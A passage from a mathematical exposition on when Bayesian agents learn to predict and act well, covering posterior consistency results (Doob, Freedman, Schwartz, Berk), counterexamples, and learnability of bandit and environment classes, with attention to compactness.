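An agent might also want accurate probabilities for events in the distant future. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that it gets them if $\mu$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $\xi$, which means that every event with probability 0 under $\xi$ also has probability 0 under $\mu$. Then, with $\mu$-probability 1, the largest difference between the conditional probabilities that $\mu$ and $\xi$ assign to any future event, however remote, tends to 0. This is called merging. Dominance implies absolute continuity, so the beliefs of an agent with a countable class merge with whichever hypothesis in the class is true.

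Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved the converse, as Ryabko notes in *Characterizing predictable classes of processes* (2009), and *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) also shows that absolute continuity is essentially necessary. This rules out merging even for simple classes. For example, Ryabko points out that no agent merges with every coin. Let $F_p$ be the event that the long-run frequency of heads is $p$. Under the coin with chance $p$ of heads, $F_p$ has probability 1, so an agent that merges with this coin must give $F_p$ positive probability. But these events are disjoint, and an agent can give positive probability to only countably many disjoint events.

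An agent with a uniform prior over coins still learns to predict the next toss. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, it gives heads probability $(h+1)/(n+2)$, which converges to the right value for every coin. But however many tosses it sees, it gives probability 0 to each $F_p$, the event that the long-run frequency of heads is $p$. The class of coins is compact under weak convergence, so compactness in this sense does not ensure merging.

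A single agent can merge with every hypothesis in a class exactly when the class is separable in total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any event. Separable means that some countable set of hypotheses is dense in the class. If the agent's prior is a mixture that gives each hypothesis in that set positive weight, any event with probability 0 under the mixture also has probability 0 under each of them, and therefore under their limits. This is enough for the agent to merge with every hypothesis in the class. Conversely, if one agent merges with every hypothesis, each hypothesis has a density with respect to the agent's distribution, and the space of such densities is separable. Compactness in total variation implies separability but isn't necessary for it.

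Non-Bayesian methods can't improve on this. Ryabko proves that if some predictor merges with every member of a class, so does a mixture of countably many of its members. The same holds for the weaker goal of making the average relative entropy per step tend to 0.

### Doob's theorem

Posterior concentration is easiest to study when the observations are independent draws from one unknown distribution $P_\theta$. Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that the posterior then concentrates on the true $\theta$, except perhaps when $\theta$ lies in a set of prior probability 0. His theorem requires that different parameters give different distributions and that the parameters and observations lie in Polish spaces or measurable subsets of them, but it doesn't require compactness.

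*A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a complete proof. By the law of large numbers, an infinite sequence of observations determines the probability of every set in a suitable countable list. These probabilities fix $P_\theta$ and therefore $\theta$, so the probability that $\theta$ lies in a set $B$, given all the data, is either 0 or 1. The agent's probability for $B$ after $n$ observations is a bounded martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value. Such a martingale converges, here to the probability of $B$ given all the data. The hard part of the proof is showing that $\theta$ is a measurable function of the data.

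The theorem doesn't cover the opening example, where the two hypotheses differ only about the first toss, because even infinite data don't reveal which hypothesis is true. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) gives another example of failure, in which the observations are independent but not identically distributed.

The guarantee in Doob's theorem depends on the prior. If the prior puts all its mass on one parameter, the theorem still applies, but the agent can't learn that any other parameter is true. If the class is countable and every hypothesis has positive weight, no hypothesis can be an exception to convergence. Miller defends the theorem for finite-dimensional classes, where the set of exceptions has volume 0 if the prior has positive density everywhere. But he grants that we can't use the theorem to tell whether a given parameter is an exception, and that in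 infinite dimensions the set of exceptions can be very large.

### Freedman's counterexample

David Freedman's *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case* (1963) showed how bad the exceptions to convergence can be. It studied independent observations with finitely or countably many possible values. With finitely many, the posterior concentrates on the truth exactly when the truth is in the prior's support, meaning that every neighbourhood of the truth has positive prior probability.

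To see why, let $P_0$ be the true distribution. After $n$ observations, the likelihood of a hypothesis $Q$ relative to that of $P_0$ is roughly $e^{-nD(Q)}$, where

$$D(Q) = \sum_i P_0(i) \ln\frac{P_0(i)}{Q(i)}$$

is the relative entropy of $P_0$ with respect to $Q$. With finitely many values, $D$ is continuous at $P_0$, so hypotheses close to $P_0$ have small $D$. Outside any neighbourhood of $P_0$, $D$ stays above some positive number. The nearby hypotheses therefore win at an exponential rate. For a $k$-sided die, *On the Uniform Consistency of Bayes Estimates for Multinomial Probabilities* (1990) proves that posteriors concentrate near the observed frequencies for every sequence of throws, uniformly over priors that put enough mass on all reasonable sets.

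With countably many values, a hypothesis can be close to $P_0$ and still have infinite $D$, because it may give probability 0 to some rare value. A simplified version of Freedman's construction uses this. Let the true distribution $P_0$ give each positive integer $i$ probability $2^{-i}$. Let $P_m$ be $P_0$ with the probabilities of all values above $m$ set to 0 and the rest rescaled to sum to 1. The agent gives half its prior weight to a false hypothesis $Q$, with $Q(i) = 2 \cdot 3^{-i}$, and divides the other half among $P_1, P_2, \ldots$ in proportion to $e^{-4^m}$. Since the $P_m$ converge to $P_0$, the truth is in the prior's support.

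The first observation above $m$ rules out $P_m$. After $n$ observations, the largest value so far is typically near $\log_2 n$, so the surviving $P_m$ have a total prior weight of roughly $e^{-n^2}$. Their likelihoods exceed that of $P_0$ by a factor that grows no faster than a power of $n$. The likelihood of $Q$ relative to $P_0$ falls at about $e^{-0.118n}$, much more slowly than $e^{-n^2}$. The posterior therefore converges on $Q$, and the agent ends up giving the value 1 probability 2/3 when the true probability is 1/2.

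If the weights of the $P_m$ are proportional to $2^{-m}$ instead, the surviving $P_m$ have total weight of order $1/n$, which shrinks more slowly than $e^{-0.118n}$, so the posterior concentrates on $P_0$. The two priors have the same support. Adding $\infty$ as a possible value makes the set of all distributions compact, but under the first prior the posterior still converges on $Q$. With finitely many values, the set was compact and $D$ was also continuous at the truth.

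Freedman proved that if the true distribution gives infinitely many values positive probability, then for any false distribution there is a prior that has the true one in its support but makes the agent's beliefs converge on the false one. He also constructed a prior that gives positive probability to every open set but is consistent only for a topologically small set of true distributions. He explained that the agent sees only finitely many values at any stage but must draw conclusions about all of them, so a prior with "a serious prejudice about the shape of the tails" leads to disaster.

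Some statisticians objected that one has to know the truth to construct the bad prior. According to Kleijn (2016), in *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits*, Freedman answered this in 1965 by proving that the pairs of a truth and a prior for which the posterior behaves acceptably form a meagre set, a countable union of nowhere dense sets. Failure is typical in this topological sense, though people don't choose priors at random from a topological space. Kleijn concludes only that a condition on the prior is missing, not that Bayesian methods fail in general. But priors built from ordinary components can also fail. *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case* (Freedman and Diaconis, 1983) showed that a mixture of a well-behaved prior and a single point mass can be inconsistent.

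### Schwartz's conditions

Lorraine Schwartz supplied the missing condition. Schwartz (1965), in *On Bayes Procedures*, proved that the posterior probability outside a neighbourhood $V$ of the truth tends to 0 under two main conditions:

- For every $\varepsilon > 0$, the prior gives positive probability to hypotheses in $V$ with $D < \varepsilon$.
- Some sequence of statistical tests tells the truth from the hypotheses outside $V$, with error probabilities that tend to 0 uniformly over those hypotheses.

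The proof compares two averages of the likelihood relative to the truth. The average over hypotheses with small $D$ eventually stays above $e^{-2\varepsilon n}$, while the tests keep the average over hypotheses outside $V$ below $e^{-rn}$ for some $r > 0$. If $\varepsilon < r/2$, the ratio of the second average to the first tends to 0.

The first condition is there because of an example on a compact space. Schwartz considers probability densities on [0, 1] with a parameter $\theta$ in [0, 1/2]. The truth is the uniform density, at $\theta = 0$, and the densities converge to it in total variation as $\theta$ tends to 0. But part of each density is so low near 0 that $D$ grows like $\ln(1/\theta)$. Maximum likelihood estimates converge to the truth, and so does the posterior from a uniform prior. But a prior whose density vanishes fast enough near $\theta = 0$ leads to an inconsistent posterior,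 even though it gives every neighbourhood of the truth positive probability. Compactness can't prevent this because $D$ is 0 at the truth but large at nearby hypotheses, so it is not upper semicontinuous there.

Compactness can help with the second condition. On a locally compact space, Schwartz needs only a test that separates the truth from everything outside one compact neighbourhood. If the distributions vary continuously in total variation within that neighbourhood, tests for smaller neighbourhoods follow. Kleijn explains that uniform tests usually come from the minimax theorem, which requires convexity, compactness and continuity. If tests only have to work on average under the prior, they exist for any Polish class with independent, identically distributed observations, and they are enough to prove Doob's theorem.

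Schwartz's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the integer example, every $P_m$ has infinite $D$, but the posterior is consistent when the prior weights are proportional to $2^{-m}$. Kleijn gives a less artificial case, a density on an interval of known width but unknown location. Shifting the interval at all makes $D$ infinite, but the posterior still concentrates at the true location.

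### Why a tight prior is not enough

For a class that isn't compact, uniform tests against all distant hypotheses may not exist. Andrew Barron, Mark Schervish and Larry Wasserman in 1999, and Subhashis Ghosal, Jayanta Ghosh and Aad van der Vaart in 2000, extended Schwartz's approach with sieves. A sieve is a growing sequence of well-behaved sets $F_1, F_2, \ldots$ of hypotheses. A typical pair of conditions is that, for some $c > 0$ and a small enough $\beta$,

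$$\Pi(\text{outside } F_n) \le e^{-cn} \quad\text{and}\quad \ln N_n \le \beta n,$$

where $\Pi$ is the prior and $N_n$ is the number of small balls it takes to cover $F_n$.

Under the truth, the expected likelihood ratio of any hypothesis to the truth is at most 1. So the hypotheses outside $F_n$ together contribute at most their prior mass, $e^{-cn}$, in expectation. Schwartz's first condition ensures that hypotheses near the truth contribute more. Inside $F_n$, a separate test for each ball away from the truth has an error probability of at most $e^{-rn}$. The probability that at least one test errs is therefore at most $N_n e^{-rn}$, which tends to 0 if $\beta < r$. Ghosal and colleagues let the radius $\varepsilon_n$ of the balls shrink and replace $n$ in the exponents with $n\varepsilon_n^2$, which shows how fast the posterior concentrates.

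Any single prior on a Polish space is tight, as the first section showed, so it meets the first sieve condition with compact sets as the $F_n$. Compactness ensures that finitely many balls cover each $F_n$, but the number needed may still grow faster than $e^{\beta n}$ for every $\beta$.

Linero (2026), in *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency*, shows how much the prior's tails matter with a mistake that he came across as a reviewer. The agent wants to learn an unknown continuous distribution $P_0$. It uses a Dirichlet process, a standard prior over distributions, centred on an initial guess $H$. A number $\alpha$ measures its confidence in $H$. After $N$ observations, the agent's estimate is

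$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+N}\,H + \frac{N}{\alpha+N}\,\mathbb{P}_N,$$

where $\mathbb{P}_N$ is the distribution of the observations so far. With $\alpha$ fixed, the estimate converges to the truth.

Now suppose the agent also puts a prior on $\alpha$ and learns $\alpha$ from the data. Every distribution drawn from a Dirichlet process is discrete, so the agent expects some observations to repeat, especially if $\alpha$ is small. If the data come from a continuous distribution, no observations repeat, and the agent takes this as evidence that $\alpha$ is large and puts more weight on $H$. Only the tail of the prior on $\alpha$ limits how large the agent's estimate of $\alpha$ becomes.

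| Tail of the prior on $\alpha$ | Behaviour of $\alpha/N$ | Posterior converges on |
|---|---|---|
| Light (half-normal) | Tends to 0 | The truth $P_0$ |
| Exponential ($e^{-c\alpha}$) | Tends to a constant $t$ | A mixture of $P_0$ and $H$ |
| Heavy (half-Cauchy) | Tends to infinity | The initial guess $H$ |

In the exponential case, $t$ solves $1/t - \ln(1 + 1/t) = c$. For $c = 1$, the agent ends up with 68% of its weight on the truth and 32% on $H$. All three priors are tight, and they have full support if $H$ does. To distort the estimate, $\alpha$ has to be of order $N$. With a light tail, the prior probability of such an $\alpha$ shrinks faster than any exponential in $N$, but with an exponential tail, it shrinks at a rate comparable to the growth of the evidence for a large $\alpha$.

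### When the truth is outside the class

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior becomes confined to a set he called the asymptotic carrier. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) explains that this is the set of hypotheses that minimise $D$, the relative entropy of the true distribution with respect to the hypothesis.

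Such a minimum exists if the class is compact in total variation. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* includes a lemma that $D$ is lower semicontinuous when densities converge in total variation, and a lower semicontinuous function attains its minimum on a compact set. For noncompact classes, Berk assumed that hypotheses outside a large enough compact set fit the data arbitrarily badly. This assumption resembles the inf-compactness of costs in the section on infinite action sets. *Convergence rate of Markov chain methods for genomic motif discovery* (2013) relaxes Berk's assumption by splitting the region outside the compact set into finitely many pieces and controlling each one.

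Berk notes that the posterior need not converge to any distribution over the carrier, and this can happen even in a finite class. Suppose an agent gives equal prior weight to two hypotheses about a coin, that its chance of heads is 1/4 and that it is 3/4. The coin is in fact fair, so both hypotheses have the same $D$. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the posterior odds in favour of 3/4 are $3^{h-t}$. The difference $h-t$ is a random walk that takes arbitrarily large positive and negative values, so the agent becomes nearly certain of each hypothesis in turn, infinitely often. Its predicted chance of heads swings between values near 1/4 and 3/4 and never settles at 1/2. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk 1970) gives conditions under which the posterior converges to a single point even if the model is wrong.

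Without compactness, the posterior may have nowhere to settle. Let hypothesis $n$, for $n = 3, 4, 5, \ldots$, be a coin that lands heads with probability $1/2 + 1/n$, with prior weight proportional to $1/n^2$. The true coin is fair. Then

$$D(n) = -\tfrac12 \ln\left(1 - \tfrac{4}{n^2}\right) \approx \frac{2}{n^2},$$

which has infimum 0 but no minimum. Berk's assumption fails because hypotheses outside a large finite set fit better than those inside it. For any $m < n$, the posterior odds of $m$ against $n$ tend to 0, so the probability of every fixed hypothesis tends to 0 as well.

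After $T$ tosses with equally many heads and tails, the logarithm of the posterior probability of hypothesis $n$ is about $-2\ln n - 2T/n^2$, up to a constant. It peaks near $n = \sqrt{2T}$, which is about 45 after 1,000 tosses. If 516 of the 1,000 tosses land heads, the peak is instead near 32, and if 484 do, it is near 64. With exactly 500 heads, even the most probable hypothesis has a posterior probability below 1%.

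The agent's predictions still converge to 1/2. Its probability of heads exceeds 1/2 by the posterior average of $1/n$. For any $N$, the hypotheses with $n \le N$ eventually contribute almost nothing to this average, and the others contribute at most $1/N$. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the agent gives heads a probability of about 0.513. The bound $\ln(1/w)$ doesn't apply because the truth has prior weight 0, but the more general inequality does. With the best $n$ for each number of tosses $T$, it limits the total expected relative entropy to about $\ln(2T) + 0.07$, or 7.7 for 1,000 tosses. The average per toss therefore tends to 0, although the total may grow without limit.

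However, the agent's opinions never merge with the truth, because it always gives probability 0 to the event that the long-run frequency of heads is exactly 1/2. Adding the fair coin to the class makes the class compact. If the fair coin has any positive prior weight, then every hypothesis in this countable class has positive weight, so by Doob's theorem the posterior concentrates on the fair coin and the agent's opinions merge with the truth.

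## Which classes of environments can an agent learn to act well in?

An agent can predict well and still act badly. The guarantees in the previous section cover only the actions the agent takes. To act well, it may have to try unfamiliar actions, and some of these may have bad results.

Let rewards lie in [0, 1], and let $V_\gamma(\pi, \nu) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$ be the value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$. The regret of $\pi$ is its shortfall from the best attainable value:

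$$\mathrm{Reg}_\gamma(\pi, \nu) = \sup_{\pi'} V_\gamma(\pi', \nu) - V_\gamma(\pi, \nu).$$

A hypothesis class is learnable if there are policies $\pi_\gamma$, one for each discount factor $\gamma$, whose regret tends to 0 in every environment of the class as $\gamma$ tends to 1, which gives the agent more time to explore. The class is uniformly learnable if the largest regret over the class also tends to 0. Uniform learnability therefore requires a single bound, valid in every environment, on how long the agent needs to reach a given level of regret, whereas under ordinary learnability that time can vary between environments without an upper limit.

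### Irreversible mistakes

A compact class may not be learnable. Take the class containing only HeavenHell and its mirror image from the first section, with reward 1 per step in heaven and 0 in hell. This class is compact because it is finite. A policy that goes left with probability $p$ has regret $1 - p$ in HeavenHell and $p$ in the mirror image. These regrets add up to 1 for every $\gamma$, so they can't both tend to 0. The agent's first action is a trap, an irreversible step whose outcome it can't find out in advance.

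Agents can learn many classes in which they can undo their mistakes. For example, any class of environments with finitely many hidden states is learnable if the agent can always get from any state to any other.

Making a learnable class compact can make it unlearnable. In environment $L_n$, going left at the first step gives reward 1 forever, while going right gives $n$ steps of reward 0 and then reward 1 forever. Let $R_n$ be its mirror image. A wrong first step loses $1 - \gamma^n$, which tends to 0 as $\gamma$ tends to 1, so every policy learns the class of all $L_n$ and $R_n$. But as $n$ grows, $L_n$ converges to HeavenHell and $R_n$ to its mirror image. Adding these two limits makes the class compact and unlearnable.

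Missing limits do not affect uniform learnability in this way. When there are finitely many actions and observations, and rewards are a fixed function of the history, a policy's regret at a given $\gamma$ is continuous in the environment. Its supremum over a class therefore equals its supremum over the closure of the class, which is compact. So a class is uniformly learnable exactly when its closure is.

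### A combination lock

A compact class can also be learnable without being uniformly learnable. Suppose an agent has two buttons and faces a lock that opens once the agent's latest presses spell out a secret code of finite length. The agent gets reward 0 per step until the lock opens and 1 per step afterwards. The class has one environment for each code, plus one in which the lock never opens. It is compact because any sequence of these locks either repeats one lock infinitely often or has a subsequence with longer and longer codes, which converges to the lock that never opens.

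An agent that tries all codes in order of length opens any given lock after a fixed number of steps, and the reward lost during those steps tends to 0 as $\gamma$ tends to 1. So the class is learnable. But there are $2^n$ codes of length $n$, and an agent tries at most $T$ of them in $T$ presses. Suppose $\gamma = 0.999$ and the code has 20 digits. An agent that knew the code could get a return of about 0.98. An agent that doesn't know it has less than a 0.5% chance of opening a randomly chosen lock within 5,000 steps, and all later steps together can add less than 0.007 to its return. Its average regret over the codes is therefore above 0.96, so its regret is above 0.96 for at least one code. If the codes get longer as $\gamma$ tends to 1, this bound tends to 1.

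### A better arm among infinitely many

In a bandit problem, the payoff of each action, or "arm", depends only on that action and on chance. Bandits have no traps, but an agent with infinitely many arms can still fail to learn to act well.

Suppose the arms are the positive integers. An ordinary arm pays 1 with probability 1/2 and otherwise 0. In instance $j$ of the problem, arm $j$ pays 1 with probability $1/2 + \varepsilon$ and all other arms are ordinary. Fix a learner and a number of pulls $T$. Let $p_j$ be the probability that the learner would pull arm $j$ at least once if every arm were ordinary. It tries at most $T$ arms, so the $p_j$ add up to at most $T$, and at least one of the first $N$ arms has $p_j \le T/N$. In instance $j$, nothing differs from the all-ordinary case until the learner first pulls arm $j$, so its chance of ever doing so is still $p_j$. Its expected total regret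 is therefore at least

$$\left(1 - \frac{T}{N}\right)\varepsilon T.$$

With $N = 100T$, this is 99% of the regret of a learner that never finds the better arm.

If instances converge when the payoffs of each arm converge, adding the instance in which all arms are ordinary makes the hypothesis class compact. The lower bound still holds, because it depends on the set of arms, which isn't compact.

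In this argument, the bad instance depends on $T$. If the instance is fixed first, the learner can succeed by gradually trying more arms. For example, if each arm always gave its expected reward, a learner that tried arms 1, 2, 3, … in turn would find arm $j$ within $j$ pulls and lose less than $j\varepsilon$ in total. The class is therefore learnable, but not uniformly.

### Bandits in metric spaces

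The integer arms are hard to search because the payoff of one arm reveals nothing about any other. Kleinberg, Slivkins and Upfal (2013), in *Bandits and Experts in Metric Spaces*, study arms that form a metric space, with expected payoffs $\mu$ that satisfy

$$|\mu(x) - \mu(y)| \le D(x, y).$$

The learner knows the distances $D$, so testing one arm also narrows the possible payoffs of its neighbours. For example, a website choosing between thousands of adverts can generalise from one advert to similar ones.

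If the arms are the points of [0, 1], the learner can restrict itself to $k$ evenly spaced arms. One of them is within about $1/k$ of the best payoff, so the restriction adds at most about $T/k$ to the regret over $T$ pulls. Finding the best of the $k$ arms adds roughly $\sqrt{kT}$, ignoring a logarithmic factor. The two terms are equal when $k = T^{1/3}$, which gives a total regret of order $T^{2/3}$. For a million pulls, the learner tests about 100 arms and loses roughly 0.01 per pull. No algorithm achieves an exponent smaller than 2/3 for every payoff function.

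In a general space, let $N(\delta)$ be the number of balls of radius $\delta$ needed to cover the arms. The same calculation gives an average regret of about $\delta + \sqrt{N(\delta)/T}$. If the space is totally bounded, $N(\delta)$ is finite for every $\delta$, so the learner can shrink $\delta$ slowly enough as $T$ grows that the average regret tends to 0. Every compact space is totally bounded, so learning is possible there, at a rate determined by the covering numbers $N(\delta)$.

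In *Sharp Dichotomies for Regret Minimization in Metric Spaces*, Kleinberg and Slivkins (2009) classify the possible rates of regret. They consider bounds of the form $R(t) \le C f(t)$ on the total regret after $t$ pulls, where the constant $C$ may depend on the payoffs but the rate $f$ may not. Which rates are possible depends on the completion of the space, which is the space with any missing limit points added.

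| Completion of the space of arms | Rates that some algorithm achieves | Rates that no algorithm achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | $\log t$ | Any slower than $\log t$ |
| Compact, countably infinite | Any faster-growing than $\log t$ | $\log t$ |
| Compact, uncountable | Some sublinear rate | Any slower than $\sqrt t$ |
| Not compact | Linear | Any sublinear rate |

No metric space has a best rate, such as $t^{1/4}$, strictly between the rates in the second and third rows. Some compact spaces have covering numbers so large that no power $t^c$ with $c < 1$ is achievable, although some sublinear rate is.

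A learner doesn't need the space of arms to contain its limit points, because only the completion matters. For example, the payoff $1 - x$ has no maximum on (0, 1], but this interval works as well as [0, 1] because arms close to 0 are nearly as good as 0 itself. Of the two conditions that make a metric space compact, learning here requires total boundedness but not completeness.

The last row of the table means that on a non-compact space, no algorithm has a sublinear regret bound that holds for all payoffs. Kleinberg and Slivkins's theorem implies that for every algorithm and every sublinear $f$, there are payoffs for which regret exceeds any constant multiple of $f(t)$ at infinitely many times. Their abstract makes the stronger claim that "no algorithm has regret $o(t)$", but regret can still be sublinear for any fixed payoffs. If the space has a countable dense subset, the learner can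 list the arms in it and slowly extend its search down the list. For every $\delta$, some listed arm has a payoff within $\delta$ of the supremum, so average regret tends to 0, at a speed that depends on the payoffs.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove the theorem with an infinite sequence of special arms, because the constant $C$ could be large enough to cover the regret from finding a single better arm. The $k$th special arm is placed at random in a group of $4^{t_k}$ arms, and its payoff is $r_k$ below the supremum, where $r_k$ halves each time $k$ increases by one. For all large $k$, the learner uses at least half of its first $t_k$ pulls on arms no better than the $k$th, so its regret is at least $r_k t_k/2$. The times $t_k$ are so far apart that this bound exceeds $\tfrac{k}{2} f(t_k)$.

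The result holds even if the learner sees the payoffs of all arms after every round. In the construction, the payoff of an ordinary arm goes up or down at random in each round, while that of a special arm always goes up. After $t$ rounds, a fraction $2^{-t}$ of the ordinary arms have had payoffs that went up every time, so a group of $4^t$ arms contains about $2^t$ that look just like the special one.

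### Countable classes and prior weights

For a countable class, an agent can give every environment $\nu$ a prior weight $w_\nu > 0$. Such a prior is called non-dogmatic. The Bayesian regret of a policy is its average regret under the prior,

$$B_\gamma(\pi) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\mathrm{Reg}_\gamma(\pi, \nu).$$

No term is negative, so each is at most the whole sum, and

$$\mathrm{Reg}_\gamma(\pi, \nu) \le \frac{B_\gamma(\pi)}{w_\nu}.$$

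If the Bayesian regret is 0.00001 and the true environment has weight 1/1000, the agent's actual regret is at most 0.01.

It follows that a Bayes-optimal agent learns every countable learnable class. Let $\pi_\gamma$ be policies that learn the class. For any $\delta > 0$, finitely many environments have all but $\delta$ of the prior weight. Regret in each of these tends to 0, and the others contribute at most $\delta$, so $B_\gamma(\pi_\gamma)$ tends to 0. The Bayes-optimal policy has the lowest Bayesian regret, so its Bayesian regret also tends to 0. By the inequality, so does its regret in each environment.

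A countable class is learnable whenever all its finite subsets are. If the environments are listed in order, then for each $N$ there is a $\gamma_N$ beyond which some policy has regret at most $1/N$ in each of the first $N$ environments. The $\gamma_N$ can be chosen to increase to 1. When $\gamma$ lies between $\gamma_N$ and $\gamma_{N+1}$, the agent uses a policy that meets the $1/N$ bound, so its regret in each environment tends to 0 as $\gamma$ tends to 1. The lock and the integer arms are both such classes.

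A small prior weight $w$ on the true environment weakens the guarantee much more for acting than for predicting. In the previous section, the total prediction error was at most $\ln(1/w)$. Here the bound on regret has a factor of $1/w$, which can't be smaller in general because of traps. Suppose the agent gives HeavenHell weight $w < 1/2$ and its mirror image weight $1 - w$. The Bayes-optimal policy goes right, so its Bayesian regret is $w$. If HeavenHell is true, the policy's regret is 1, which equals the Bayesian regret divided by the prior weight, $w/w$.

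The same factor appears in searches without traps. Give arm $j$ of the noiseless integer bandit a prior weight $w_j$. At most $1/w_j$ arms have a weight of $w_j$ or more, so a learner that tries the arms in order of decreasing weight finds arm $j$ within $1/w_j$ pulls, and its total regret is below $\varepsilon/w_j$. If an arm with an $\ell$-bit description has weight $2^{-\ell}$, the regret bound doubles with every extra bit, while the bound for prediction grows by only $\ln 2$ per bit.

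Supervised learning, where a learner predicts the labels of new inputs from labelled examples, has a similar gap between uniform and non-uniform guarantees. *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation* (2026) describes a countable class for which no deterministic learner can guarantee an excess squared error below 1/4, however many examples it sees. A learner can guarantee 1/4 by always predicting 1/2. But if the constants in the guarantee may depend on the true distribution and the class, there is an algorithm whose error falls almost exponentially with the number of examples.

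For yes-or-no labels without noise, Bousquet and colleagues proved in 2021 that the best non-uniform rate is always one of three kinds: exponential, proportional to $1/n$, or arbitrarily slow. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025) contrasts this with uniform guarantees, where the error either falls like $1/n$ or stays bounded away from 0. According to *Marginal-Nonuniform Multiclass Learning* (2026), such notions of learning differ only in the order of their quantifiers. The paper studies an intermediate notion, in which the constant may depend on the distribution of the inputs. With two labels, the classes learnable at some fixed rate under this notion are exactly the uniformly learnable ones, but this fails with more labels.

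### Learning whenever learning is possible

The results so far restrict the class of environments. One can instead allow every reward rule and ask which sequences of situations make learning possible. *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible* (Hanneke, 2017) does this for supervised learning, where the inputs come from a random process and the learner must be able to learn any measurable function of them. If the learner sees labels only for a limited time, the learnable processes are those that satisfy condition $C_1$. This condition requires that whenever sets $A_1 \supseteq A_2 \supseteq \cdots$ have no point in common, the expected long-run frequency of inputs in $A_k$ tends to 0 as $k$ grows. Independent draws from any fixed distribution satisfy $C_1$.

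On the integers, $C_1$ is a form of tightness, since it requires that inputs beyond $k$ become rare in the long run as $k$ grows. On other spaces it demands more than tightness. The inputs 1, 1/2, 1/3, … all lie in the compact interval [0, 1], but they violate $C_1$ because the sets $A_k = \{1/k, 1/(k+1), \ldots\}$ have no common point and each contains all but finitely many of the inputs. Nobody can learn an arbitrary function from these inputs, because each one is new and its label need not resemble those of its neighbours. Compactness of the input space helps only if the function is continuous.

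Hanneke found a single learner that succeeds on every $C_1$ process if it can keep adjusting to new inputs after the labels stop. No single learner succeeds on all of them if its prediction rule must stay fixed once the labels stop. He also argues that no statistical test can reliably determine whether a process is learnable, so learnability has to be assumed.

*Contextual Bandits and Optimistically Universal Learning* (Blanchard, Hanneke and Jaillet, 2023) extends the theory to agents that act. At each step the agent sees a context, such as a customer's profile, and picks an action. The expected reward depends only on the context and the action, so there are no traps. The agent succeeds if its average regret against every fixed rule for choosing actions tends to 0.

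Their results also involve a condition weaker than $C_1$, called $C_2$, which requires that for any sequence of disjoint sets, the number of sets visited by time $T$ grows more slowly than $T$. For example, suppose the context is the number $k$ from step $2^k$ to step $2^{k+1} - 1$. This process satisfies $C_2$ because it visits about $\log_2 T$ contexts by time $T$. It violates $C_1$ because it eventually leaves every finite set of contexts and never returns.

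The table shows which processes allow an agent to learn when rewards are bounded. Continuity here describes how the expected reward varies with the action, and uniform continuity requires the same standard of continuity in every context.

| Set of actions | Any reward rule | Continuous rewards | Uniformly continuous rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite, at least two | $C_2$ | $C_2$ | $C_2$ |
| Infinite, totally bounded | $C_1$ if countable, otherwise none | $C_1$ | $C_2$ |
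| Infinite, not totally bounded | $C_1$ if countable, otherwise none | $C_1$ | $C_1$ |

The process with lengthening runs shows why learning is harder with countably infinitely many actions than with finitely many. With finitely many actions, the agent can learn each context from scratch, because context $k$ lasts $2^k$ steps. With infinitely many, we can give each context its own good action, chosen at random from $2 \cdot 2^k$ candidates. The agent then has at most an even chance of finding it before the context changes. Blanchard and colleagues use essentially this construction to prove that $C_1$ is necessary.

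With uncountably many actions, an agent can fail forever on a single instance. Suppose one secret number in [0, 1] gives reward 1 and all others give reward 0. If we draw the secret number from a continuous distribution, the agent has probability 0 of choosing it at each step, and therefore probability 0 of ever choosing it. The set of actions is compact, but the rewards aren't continuous. With continuous rewards, the agent can search a countable dense set of actions. If the rewards are uniformly continuous and the set of actions is totally bounded, the agent can learn under the same processes as an agent with finitely many actions.

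A constant context satisfies $C_1$, so by the result for continuous rewards, an agent can have sublinear regret on every instance of a non-compact metric bandit. By Kleinberg and Slivkins's theorem, however, no sublinear rate is common to all instances.

If rewards have no upper bound, learning requires a process that visits only finitely many distinct contexts, and with uncountably many actions it also requires continuous rewards. The reward rule also has to stay the same over time. A companion paper, *Adversarial Rewards in Universal Learning for Contextual Bandits* (Blanchard, Hanneke and Jaillet, 2023), lets the rule change. It shows that if contexts can come from a continuous distribution, no single learner then succeeds on every learnable process, even with finitely many actions. This is because some processes require the agent to treat each recurring context separately, others require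 it to generalise across contexts, and the agent can't always tell in time which kind it faces.

### When finite sub-problems are enough

A countable class is learnable if its finite subsets are, but the time needed may grow without limit from one subset to the next. *Transductive Learning Is Compact* (Asilis, Devic and colleagues, 2024) proves a compactness theorem for supervised learning that preserves the exact error rate. In transductive learning, an adversary picks $n$ inputs and a hypothesis that labels them. The learner sees all the inputs and all the labels except one, chosen at random, which it must predict. Its error is its expected loss when the adversary makes the choice that is worst for the learner.

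Suppose the loss is a distance between labels and every closed and bounded set of labels is compact, as in ordinary $n$-dimensional space. Then a learner can achieve a given error rate on the whole class exactly when learners can achieve it on every sub-problem with finitely many inputs and hypotheses. The same is true for any continuous loss on a compact set of labels, such as squared error on [0, 1].

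The proof treats a learner as a list of guesses, one for each sample with a missing label. Each hypothesis imposes one requirement, that the average loss of $n$ particular guesses is at most $\varepsilon$. The values of one guess compatible with a finite set of requirements form a compact set. By assumption, any finitely many of these sets have a common point, so by compactness all of them have a common point. The learner can use that point as its guess, and every finite set of requirements can still be met. Zorn's lemma extends the argument to all the guesses.

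Without compact balls, the error on the whole class can be twice as large as on any finite sub-problem. Asilis and colleagues construct an infinite set of labels that are all at distance 2 from one another. For each finite subset, they add a "centre" at distance 1 from the labels in the subset and 2 from the rest. If the true label comes from a known finite subset, the learner can guess that subset's centre and lose at most 1. If it could be any of the labels, every guess is at distance 2 from some of them. A factor of 2 is the largest possible for noiseless learning when the loss is a distance. Compact balls aren't always necessary, because the theorem remains exact for infinitely many labels when every wrong answer has a loss of 1.

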